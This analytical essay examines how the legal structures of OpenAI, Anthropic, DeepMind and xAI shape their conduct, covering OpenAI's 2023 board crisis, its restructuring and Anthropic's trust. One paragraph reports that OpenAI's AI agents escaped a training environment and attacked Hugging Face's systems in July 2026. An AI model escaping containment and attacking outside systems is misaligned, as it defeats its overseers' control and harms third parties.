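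Several witnesses who took the board's concerns seriously criticised how it acted. Sutskever called the process rushed and said the directors lacked experience and had received poor legal advice. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, even though she had given them evidence herself. Nadella agreed that a lack of candour would justify firing a chief executive, but testified that the board never gave him "a specific answer" when he asked what Altman had done. Sutskever and Nadella had reasons to defend Altman's return, since Sutskever's stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion and Microsoft was a defendant. Even so, the board had 52 pages of allegations and gave staff almost no details, which made it easy for them to assume that the directors had no good reason to fire Altman.

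The board was also smaller than it should have been. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them by November.

Relying on a single cloud supplier was another mistake, though one that would have been hard to avoid in 2019. Nadella testified that Microsoft was the only company that "took the risk" of investing then. By January 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and the board could probably have insisted on access to a second cloud company in the $10 billion deal.

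The board had reasons for some of its secrecy. Toner said in 2024 that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of its plan, and publishing the evidence might have exposed the colleagues who supplied it. A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and Sutskever on the board's side and persuaded some of the staff, but it would not have changed who owned the computers or what employees stood to gain from the share sale. A better-prepared board might well have upheld the dismissal, but it would still have had to negotiate with a company that could hire away OpenAI's staff.

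### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's next investors set deadlines for it to adopt a more conventional structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese company that led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could halve the round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

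In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

*Not for Private Gain* asked Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up control of the company. The letter argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. It argued that control over a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any sum of money, so directors who gave it up would breach their duty. It added that an attorney general can act against a nonprofit that neglects its mission, but in a public benefit corporation only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders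 mostly want higher returns.

OpenAI could reply that control over a lab is worth little if the lab cannot raise money. The charter's wording partly supports both sides, so the disagreement depended largely on whether investors would refuse to fund the lab if the nonprofit kept control.

In February 2025 a group led by xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Taylor led the board that rejected the bid, and DW covered his testimony about it. The rejection is weak evidence of the directors' devotion to the mission, because accepting would have given a rival control of OpenAI.

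On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, citing discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. A spokesperson said the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the company's directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, told Frazier that the change had "little impact" on his concerns. Investors' profits would no longer be capped, and the company might no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit.

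### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta that set out the conditions on which he would not object to the restructuring. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed to similar terms. The OpenAI Foundation kept more control than it would have under the 2024 plan, but lost some of the control the nonprofit had in 2019.

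| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | A board that the Foundation appoints |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance profit and public benefit | Balance both, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
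| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | Shares, amount undecided | About 26%, plus rights to more shares |

The Foundation's financial share may be better or worse than before, depending on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose the claims of investors and staff were capped at a total of $500 billion, and the nonprofit received only what was left. If total payouts reached $600 billion, the nonprofit would get $100 billion under the old rules and $156 billion with a 26% stake. If they reached $1 trillion, it would get $500 billion under the old rules and $260 billion with the stake. Leaving aside the rights to extra shares, the stake is worth more if total payouts are below about $676 billion. Ending the caps therefore gives the nonprofit more money if OpenAI is moderately successful, and less if AGI makes it enormously rich, which is the case the caps were meant for.

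Microsoft also gained from the change. The Financial Times valued its uncapped stake of about 27% at just over $200 billion in May 2026. The $92 billion that Smith had projected would have grown to about $132 billion by then if the 20% increases began in 2025. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the stake's value depends on guesses about future profits. Microsoft also gained access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models built after AGI, which its earlier contract had excluded.

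The attorneys general had power that the directors lacked in 2023. Staff could avoid the board's control by moving to Microsoft, but neither staff nor investors could move the nonprofit's assets without risking a legal fight with the states, which might have lasted past SoftBank's deadline. The investors then accepted nonprofit control, and SoftBank paid its full share before the end of 2025. This is good evidence against the view that nobody will finance a frontier lab unless the nonprofit gives up control. But the investors did get the caps removed, and *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that some had made their funding conditional on the removal.

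### The Foundation's first year

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot quoted in December 2026. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. US law would require a private foundation of that size to pay out roughly $8 billion a year, but the Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity.

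The Foundation hired more staff in 2026. Nadella testified in May that he knew of no full-time employees there before March. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026). A spokesperson said the Foundation's shares would support its mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

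The Foundation still shares most of its directors with the company. Taylor testified in May 2026 that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Two finance executives joined both boards in July. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only, which met the memorandum's requirement for a second separate director within a year. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, says the appointment satisfied the agreement's minimum requirements but not its intent.

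The critics have a point about the votes. Overruling the company takes six of the 11 directors, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them. Those nine also sit on the company's board, where they have to weigh investors' interests, but as Foundation directors they have to put the mission first. However, a board that is separate from the company can struggle to learn what is happening inside it, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Shared directors, which the memorandum allows, at least see the company's plans.

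Some directors also have business interests outside OpenAI. The critics cite evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. A director can therefore own no equity in OpenAI, which was the old test of independence, and still benefit from its deals.

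The most serious safety failure since the restructuring came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critics say OpenAI had recently dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks. The California attorney general's office is investigating the incident, and OpenAI has since called for stronger state safety rules, including independent audits. The Foundation's safety committee had the authority to demand better precautions, so the failure raises doubts about whether a few part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size.

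If OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive today, it would depend less on Microsoft than the 2023 board did, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. But employees' shares are worth far more than in 2023, so employees would have more to lose if a dismissal threatened the company's value.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. In September 2026, Altman said that public alarm about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Money may have been another reason for the delay. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. In December it was seeking up to $20 billion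 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Under the 2025 terms, the Foundation appoints the company's directors however small its stake becomes, so selling shares to the public would not by itself end nonprofit control. But the Foundation now has its own financial reason to avoid decisions that would lower OpenAI's value. If it halted a model's release and that value fell by 10%, its $167 billion stake would lose about $17 billion, roughly 17 times what it approved in grants in those eight months of 2026.

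## Have other legal structures led to different conduct?

OpenAI's competitors sell similar models to similar customers under different legal forms. Google is a conventional corporation, xAI gave up its public benefit status in 2024, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its directors. If the governance explanation is right that control is decisive, these companies should act differently when safety and profit conflict.

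### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its founders did not think this was enough. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a PBC's directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, but they are directly accountable only to shareholders.

Even shareholders have limited ways to enforce the balance. In Delaware they can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion, but since the company went public, $2 million has been enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because Delaware law protects disinterested directors who made an informed decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

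Anthropic's founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and before the company went public they gave themselves a majority of the votes on most other matters. The company's October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
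| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, but the Class F share gives them a majority of the general votes even if they give away nearly all their stock.

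Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share. If the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An outsider who bought most of the shares would therefore need several years to replace even the directors whom shareholders elect.

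The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. None of the four is mainly an AI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

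The trust is entitled to a board majority but has held one only briefly. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, which gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

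Anthropic's trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy, according to the prospectus as cited in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trust can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. The most obvious way is through the directors it appoints and can remove. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

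### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's weak point was that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Its outside lawyers, writing in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), called this a "failsafe" for stockholders and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

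Critics worried that this made the trust an empty promise, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued. Outsiders could not easily judge because the trust agreement was unpublished, and it remained so three years later, in early October 2026. Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation contained no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such power had to be in the trust agreement.

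The founders' new share probably changed who can overrule the trust. Outside investors now hold less than half of the general votes and could hardly reach a supermajority without the founders. This protects the trust from shareholders who want higher profits. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which is supposed to check their decisions.

The trust would therefore be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, when staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's founders and staff would not have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, because they could vote. If they were divided, the trust's directors would have a much better chance of holding back a model.

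### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sold their company before they had secured its independence. Google bought the London lab in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. It agreed to create an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal.

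Google had little reason to agree, since it owned DeepMind and paid its bills. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived about £1.1 billion of its debts. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave the computers and models behind.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain. The following year about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

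DeepMind's case partly supports the governance explanation, because once the founders had given up control, they had nothing to bargain with. Its conventional owner was also able to drop a promise that the founders had made a condition of the sale. But DeepMind needed a rich owner to cover its losses, and if it had been independent, it would have had to find that money elsewhere.

### How xAI stopped being a PBC

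Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC found the change in state records in 2025.

Many people did not notice that xAI had stopped being a PBC. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion article that calls the PBC form "ethics-washing", still lists xAI as a PBC and criticises it for building a polluting supercomputer in Memphis. But xAI was already an ordinary company when it announced the project in June 2024, so the project is a poor example of how PBCs behave.

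xAI was a PBC for only about 14 months, which is too short for a useful comparison of its conduct before and after. But it shows how easily owners can drop the status if nobody else has a veto. At Anthropic this would be harder. Delaware law requires the board to approve a change to a company's charter before shareholders vote on it, and the trust can elect most of the board.

### Do the labs behave differently?

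Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests. In Lévesque's view, no structure so far has withstood the pressure to raise capital. According to the study's announcement, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), stock-market listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but will also give activists new ways to act as shareholders and through securities law.

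Changes to the companies' published safety commitments support this view.

| Company | Legal form at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Conventional corporation | February 2025: dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | April 2025: said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
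| xAI | Conventional corporation | May 2025: missed its own deadline for a final safety policy; July: released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | February 2026: dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready |

Anthropic's change is the most revealing, because the promise had been central to its safety policy since 2023. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay its work if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and it promised to publish regular risk reports. Its earlier policy required the board to consult the trust about such changes, so the trust had a chance to object.

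Anthropic's position in the prospectus is similar, as Mowshowitz reads it. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it will slow frontier model development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI and Google had also cited competitors when they loosened their commitments. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing predicts this behavior whatever the leader's legal form.

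But Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if it covers every conflict between mission and money. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it feared losing billions of dollars, while OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. The refusal may have helped Anthropic with some customers and recruits, but its managers could not have counted on those benefits to make up for the loss.

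Outside graders have also found differences. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an expert panel's grades for seven companies' safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. The companies with unusual structures scored higher than the conventional ones, as the governance explanation predicts. However, the gaps among the top three were small, and governance counted toward the grades, so the ranking partly reflects the structures themselves.

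The founders' beliefs could also explain the whole pattern, because people who worry about AI safety are more likely both to create a trust and to run a company cautiously. Anthropic's founders might have refused the Pentagon even if they had owned an ordinary company, and nothing suggests that the trust made them do it.

To separate the two, we would need companies whose leaders did not choose their legal structure. OpenAI comes close, because in 2025 two attorneys general pressed it to keep the nonprofit control that its leaders had planned to end. But there is no known case of the OpenAI Foundation overruling the company, so we cannot yet tell how it would use that control. The other labs chose their structures, and they also differ in age, size, products and other income. With only four companies, almost any difference in conduct fits several explanations.

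### Fried's opposite complaint

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the directors responsible for these missions have too much freedom. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026), he warned investors that these "mission" directors control both companies, may own little or no stock, and do not answer to investors. They may sacrifice profits for the benefit of humanity, though Fried doubts that humanity will benefit.

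Fried's example is Ben & Jerry's, the only other company he knows of with such directors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control with independent directors who chose their own successors and whom it could not remove. They could protect the brand's "social mission" whatever the cost to Unilever. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, and the independent board sued. Magnum, which later took over the brand, introduced term limits in December 2025 that removed the board's chair.

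The example supports Fried's claim that divided control leads to expensive fights. It is weaker evidence that mission directors ruin a business, because Ben & Jerry's grew into one of Unilever's best-known brands under this arrangement. It also partly supports Lévesque's view, since the owner got its way in Israel and eventually replaced directors who were supposed to be independent of it.

Fried considers OpenAI the riskier investment. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that also favors Anthropic's model but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Investors may welcome having that power over the trust, which is what the trust's critics object to. Fortune also reported a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement.

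Investors have not demanded control so far, even though Anthropic told them in its prospectus that their votes would generally make no difference. Shares with unequal votes are common in technology: Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because usually only founders with very promising companies can insist on keeping control. Most such founders also own a lot of stock and want its price to rise, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake.

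### Companies owned by foundations

The best case for the governance explanation comes from northern Europe, where charitable foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but about 28% of its capital. The OpenAI Foundation also controls its company with a minority stake. Anthropic's trust is less like these foundations because it has no share in the company's profits.

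Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. He and his colleagues found that those in Denmark are about as profitable as other companies, borrow less and replace their managers less often. They are also about six times as likely to survive for 40 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be run well.

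The record of foundation-owned companies is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Founders usually gave a foundation control of a company that was already making money, so these companies probably had better than average prospects from the start. They have also generally grown out of their own profits, which would be too slow for a frontier lab to keep up with its rivals. American founders have found it hard to copy the model since 1969, when Congress generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. OpenAI avoids this limit because its foundation counts as a public charity.

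Some of these companies have still raised large sums while their foundations kept control. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own most of the Danish brewer's capital. The foundation then changed the charter to require only a majority of the votes, and a year later Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner (roughly $6 billion) to help buy a British competitor. In Germany, the Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the optics company Zeiss. In 2016, the Dutch firm ASML paid €1 billion for just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes optics for ASML's chip-printing machines, which now produce the most advanced AI chips. Anthropic used the same method to raise a much larger sum, $65 billion, in May 2026.

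Foundation ownership has had a clearer effect on where profits go than on how companies compete. Novo Nordisk's foundation spends billions of kroner a year on research and other grants. But in the American insulin market, Novo behaved much like its rivals. In March 2023, Eli Lilly, Novo and Sanofi all announced within about two weeks that they would cut the list prices of some insulins by 70% or more. All three faced the same political pressure and a change in Medicaid rules that would have made high list prices expensive to keep.

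A foundation can also use its power to make a company more commercial. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pushed for faster change, and the company's chairman and six other directors agreed to leave. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chairman of the company. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the foundation got its way, but it wanted to improve the company's performance, so investors and staff had less reason to resist.

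Overlapping leadership may be a weakness. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned Danish companies did better when their leadership was more separate from the foundation's, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. They suggested that separate directors judge the company more objectively, as an outside owner would. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, shares most of its directors with the company.

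## Why did mission-led start-ups overtake richer companies?

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs). In a memo that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, which Google also owned, gave each researcher about 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain just for its Go-playing program, AlphaGo. Sutskever was asking for more hardware, so he had a reason to make the competition look strong. But even if he overestimated Google Brain's total tenfold, Google Brain still had more than 16 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

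By 2020 OpenAI led the field in large language models, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT before any richer company offered the public something comparable. Anthropic, founded in 2021, later did just as well. In May 2026 investors valued it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

The mission explanation is that people who expected AGI soon gathered in a few labs and bet on one approach together, while richer companies spread their resources over many projects. Money alone can't explain the start-ups' lead. Apple spent about $95 billion buying back its own shares in its 2024 financial year, more than 100 times what the hardware for GPT-4 cost.

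### Who went to work at OpenAI

*So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a March 2019 post by the Google robotics researcher Alex Irpan, describes how a lab's mission can affect who works there. Irpan wrote it the day after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. In his account, people who think AGI is near join OpenAI, which then acts more as if AGI were near, attracting more people who agree and putting off those who don't. He called this "not a very strong feedback loop". He fits the pattern, since he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10% and worked elsewhere. But the account was his impression, and he had no survey of researchers' beliefs to support it.

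OpenAI attracted unusually good people for its size. In January 2018 Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk a list of eight research breakthroughs that AI practitioners admired. Sutskever was behind two of them and Diederik Kingma behind a third, and both had since joined OpenAI. Brockman chose the list to impress Musk, a donor, but those three results were among the most influential of the decade.

In the same email, Brockman explained how OpenAI could keep the "moral high ground", which he thought was its biggest tool. He said it should try to remain a nonprofit, do serious safety work, give governments unbiased advice and set an example of openness. It should also make clear that it would rather lose a race than win by building something dangerous. Some researchers turned down higher pay to join OpenAI, although it also lost people to better offers.

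A good cause wasn't enough to set OpenAI apart. David Luan, an early head of engineering there, had to explain to recruits why it was more than a smaller Google Brain for people who preferred to live in San Francisco. In an interview with Latent Space, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he says his answer was to organise the lab around a few very ambitious scientific goals.

### One large bet

Luan later helped to lead Google Brain, so he saw both organisations from the inside. Researchers there received credits to buy time on chips, at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their credits. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters in 2017. Luan thinks Google would have crushed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its chips. While OpenAI was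 training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Shazeer would get there first.

Luan helped to run OpenAI, so he has an interest in crediting its success to the way it was run. Google, too, could sometimes assemble a large training run. In January 2020 it introduced Meena, a chatbot that Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, describe as briefly the best large language model in the world. Google's paper on Meena reports 30 days of training on 2,048 processor cores, which implies about a third of GPT-3's compute, although Patel and Nishball say GPT-3 used more than 4,000 times as much compute as Meena.

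The models differed far more in size. GPT-3 had more than 65 times as many parameters as Meena, a small model that Google's researchers had trained on the same text many times over. Google's credit system may have made giant projects harder, but Google still used a lot of compute on Meena, and OpenAI made a better choice about how to use its compute.

OpenAI's researchers had evidence for that choice. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of its future founders worked out in 2019, while still at OpenAI, the scaling laws that let a lab predict the gain from a bigger training run. The same team then led GPT-3's development, which used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2's. They also had a safety motive, which was to experiment with AI that could read, write and engage with human values. Anthropic wrote this account three years later and benefits from it, but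 it is the most direct evidence that a mission helped cause the bet on language models.

OpenAI hadn't planned to win with language models, though. In June 2017, Sutskever called self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with copies of themselves, "magical" and a key path to AGI. His July memo featured a video game and a robot hand that was learning to solve a Rubik's cube. In January 2018, Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path to more capable software. Work on language began as a smaller project.

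OpenAI's main advantage may have been that it could redirect its research quickly. Luan compares leading research to managing a portfolio, in which the leader moves people and chips to ideas that start to work and shuts down those that don't. He says Google didn't do this when he was there. A shared mission probably made this easier, because a researcher who mainly wants AGI to arrive safely has less reason to defend a failing project than one who needs a paper for promotion. But a determined chief executive could also move people and chips this way without a shared mission.

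OpenAI's early lead came from its belief that making a simple language model much larger would keep improving it. A broader belief in AGI was not enough. DeepMind's founders had made AGI their goal in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, and had Google's money from 2014. But they concentrated on games and ideas from neuroscience, and did not publish a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021.

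### Why Google held back

Small companies often take risks that large ones avoid, which may explain, without reference to OpenAI's mission, why it released a chatbot widely before Google did. Google had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it widely. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Google also had more income to protect, since its search business brought in about $162 billion in 2022.

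The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Suppose a chatbot would cost $1.2 billion to launch and earn $3 billion in profit before that cost, but would take $2 billion from Google's search business. A start-up with no search business would gain $1.8 billion by launching it. Google would lose $200 million, so it would do better to wait.

But once the start-up has launched, Google loses the $2 billion whatever it does. If its own chatbot could then win half of the new market, Google would earn $1.5 billion at a cost of $1.2 billion, so it should launch after all. This fits Google's decision to open its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

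Arrow's reasoning explains less about 2020, because a better model inside Google's laboratory posed no threat to its search business. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI released a chatbot before Anthropic did. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and had no older business to protect. Its mission slowed it down, because it chose to use Claude for safety research and released it only once competitors had nearly caught up.

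### How missions created competitors

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they didn't trust Google. *Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) quotes Sam Altman as writing in 2015 that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. Two years later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

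Other people later used the same argument against OpenAI. Members of the GPT-3 team left and founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. An engineer who dislikes an ordinary company's strategy usually finds another job, but one who thinks the strategy could end in catastrophe has a reason to build an alternative, and at the height of the boom investors were eager to fund it.

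Economies of scale tend to reduce the number of frontier labs, but missions have increased it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's three leaders, might not exist if their founders had trusted Google and OpenAI respectively.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic argued in 2023 that a company worried about AI should build it. It expects some of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems that are close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in small models. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers need to watch how such methods change as models grow. Outside access isn't enough, because much of the work involves retraining a model or examining its internal calculations.

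Anthropic also hopes to influence how others build AI. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influenced other labs. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its safety precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit.

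Critics object that each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry. The premise that AI is coming regardless becomes more accurate every time someone acts on it, as Altman did in 2015 and Anthropic's founders did in 2021. Anthropic acknowledged the danger in 2023, writing that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier".

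That argument is a better case for staying close to the front than for leading. A lab whose models were six months behind could do most of the same research. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. The post argues that people should treat Anthropic as a normal lab racing to improve its models. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the best models bring in the most revenue, which pays for the research, though every commercial lab can make the same argument.

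Competition has also weakened Anthropic's promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, blaming a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer that stops alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. They may well be right, and if so, even a leading safety-minded lab has less influence over the pace of development than its founders hoped.

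Anthropic's clearest change was on using AI to do AI research. In 2023 it warned that this could make the arrival of transformative AI "especially swift" and that rapid progress was itself a source of risk. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, by October 2026 this was the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

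### Rich companies that fell behind

Google's return is the best evidence against giving missions too much credit. In August 2023 Patel and Nishball predicted that its enormous computing resources would soon put it far ahead of GPT-4. They were too optimistic about the timing, since Google's best model that December was only about as good as GPT-4, but Google is now one of the three leaders. It merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 and put the combined group to work on one family of models, Gemini, which removed much of the problem Luan describes.

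Meta followed a similar course. It published many models and had far more hardware than the start-ups, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta then began spending heavily to recruit for Meta Superintelligence Labs. In September 2026 its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, still said only that Meta's latest model was getting closer to those of OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

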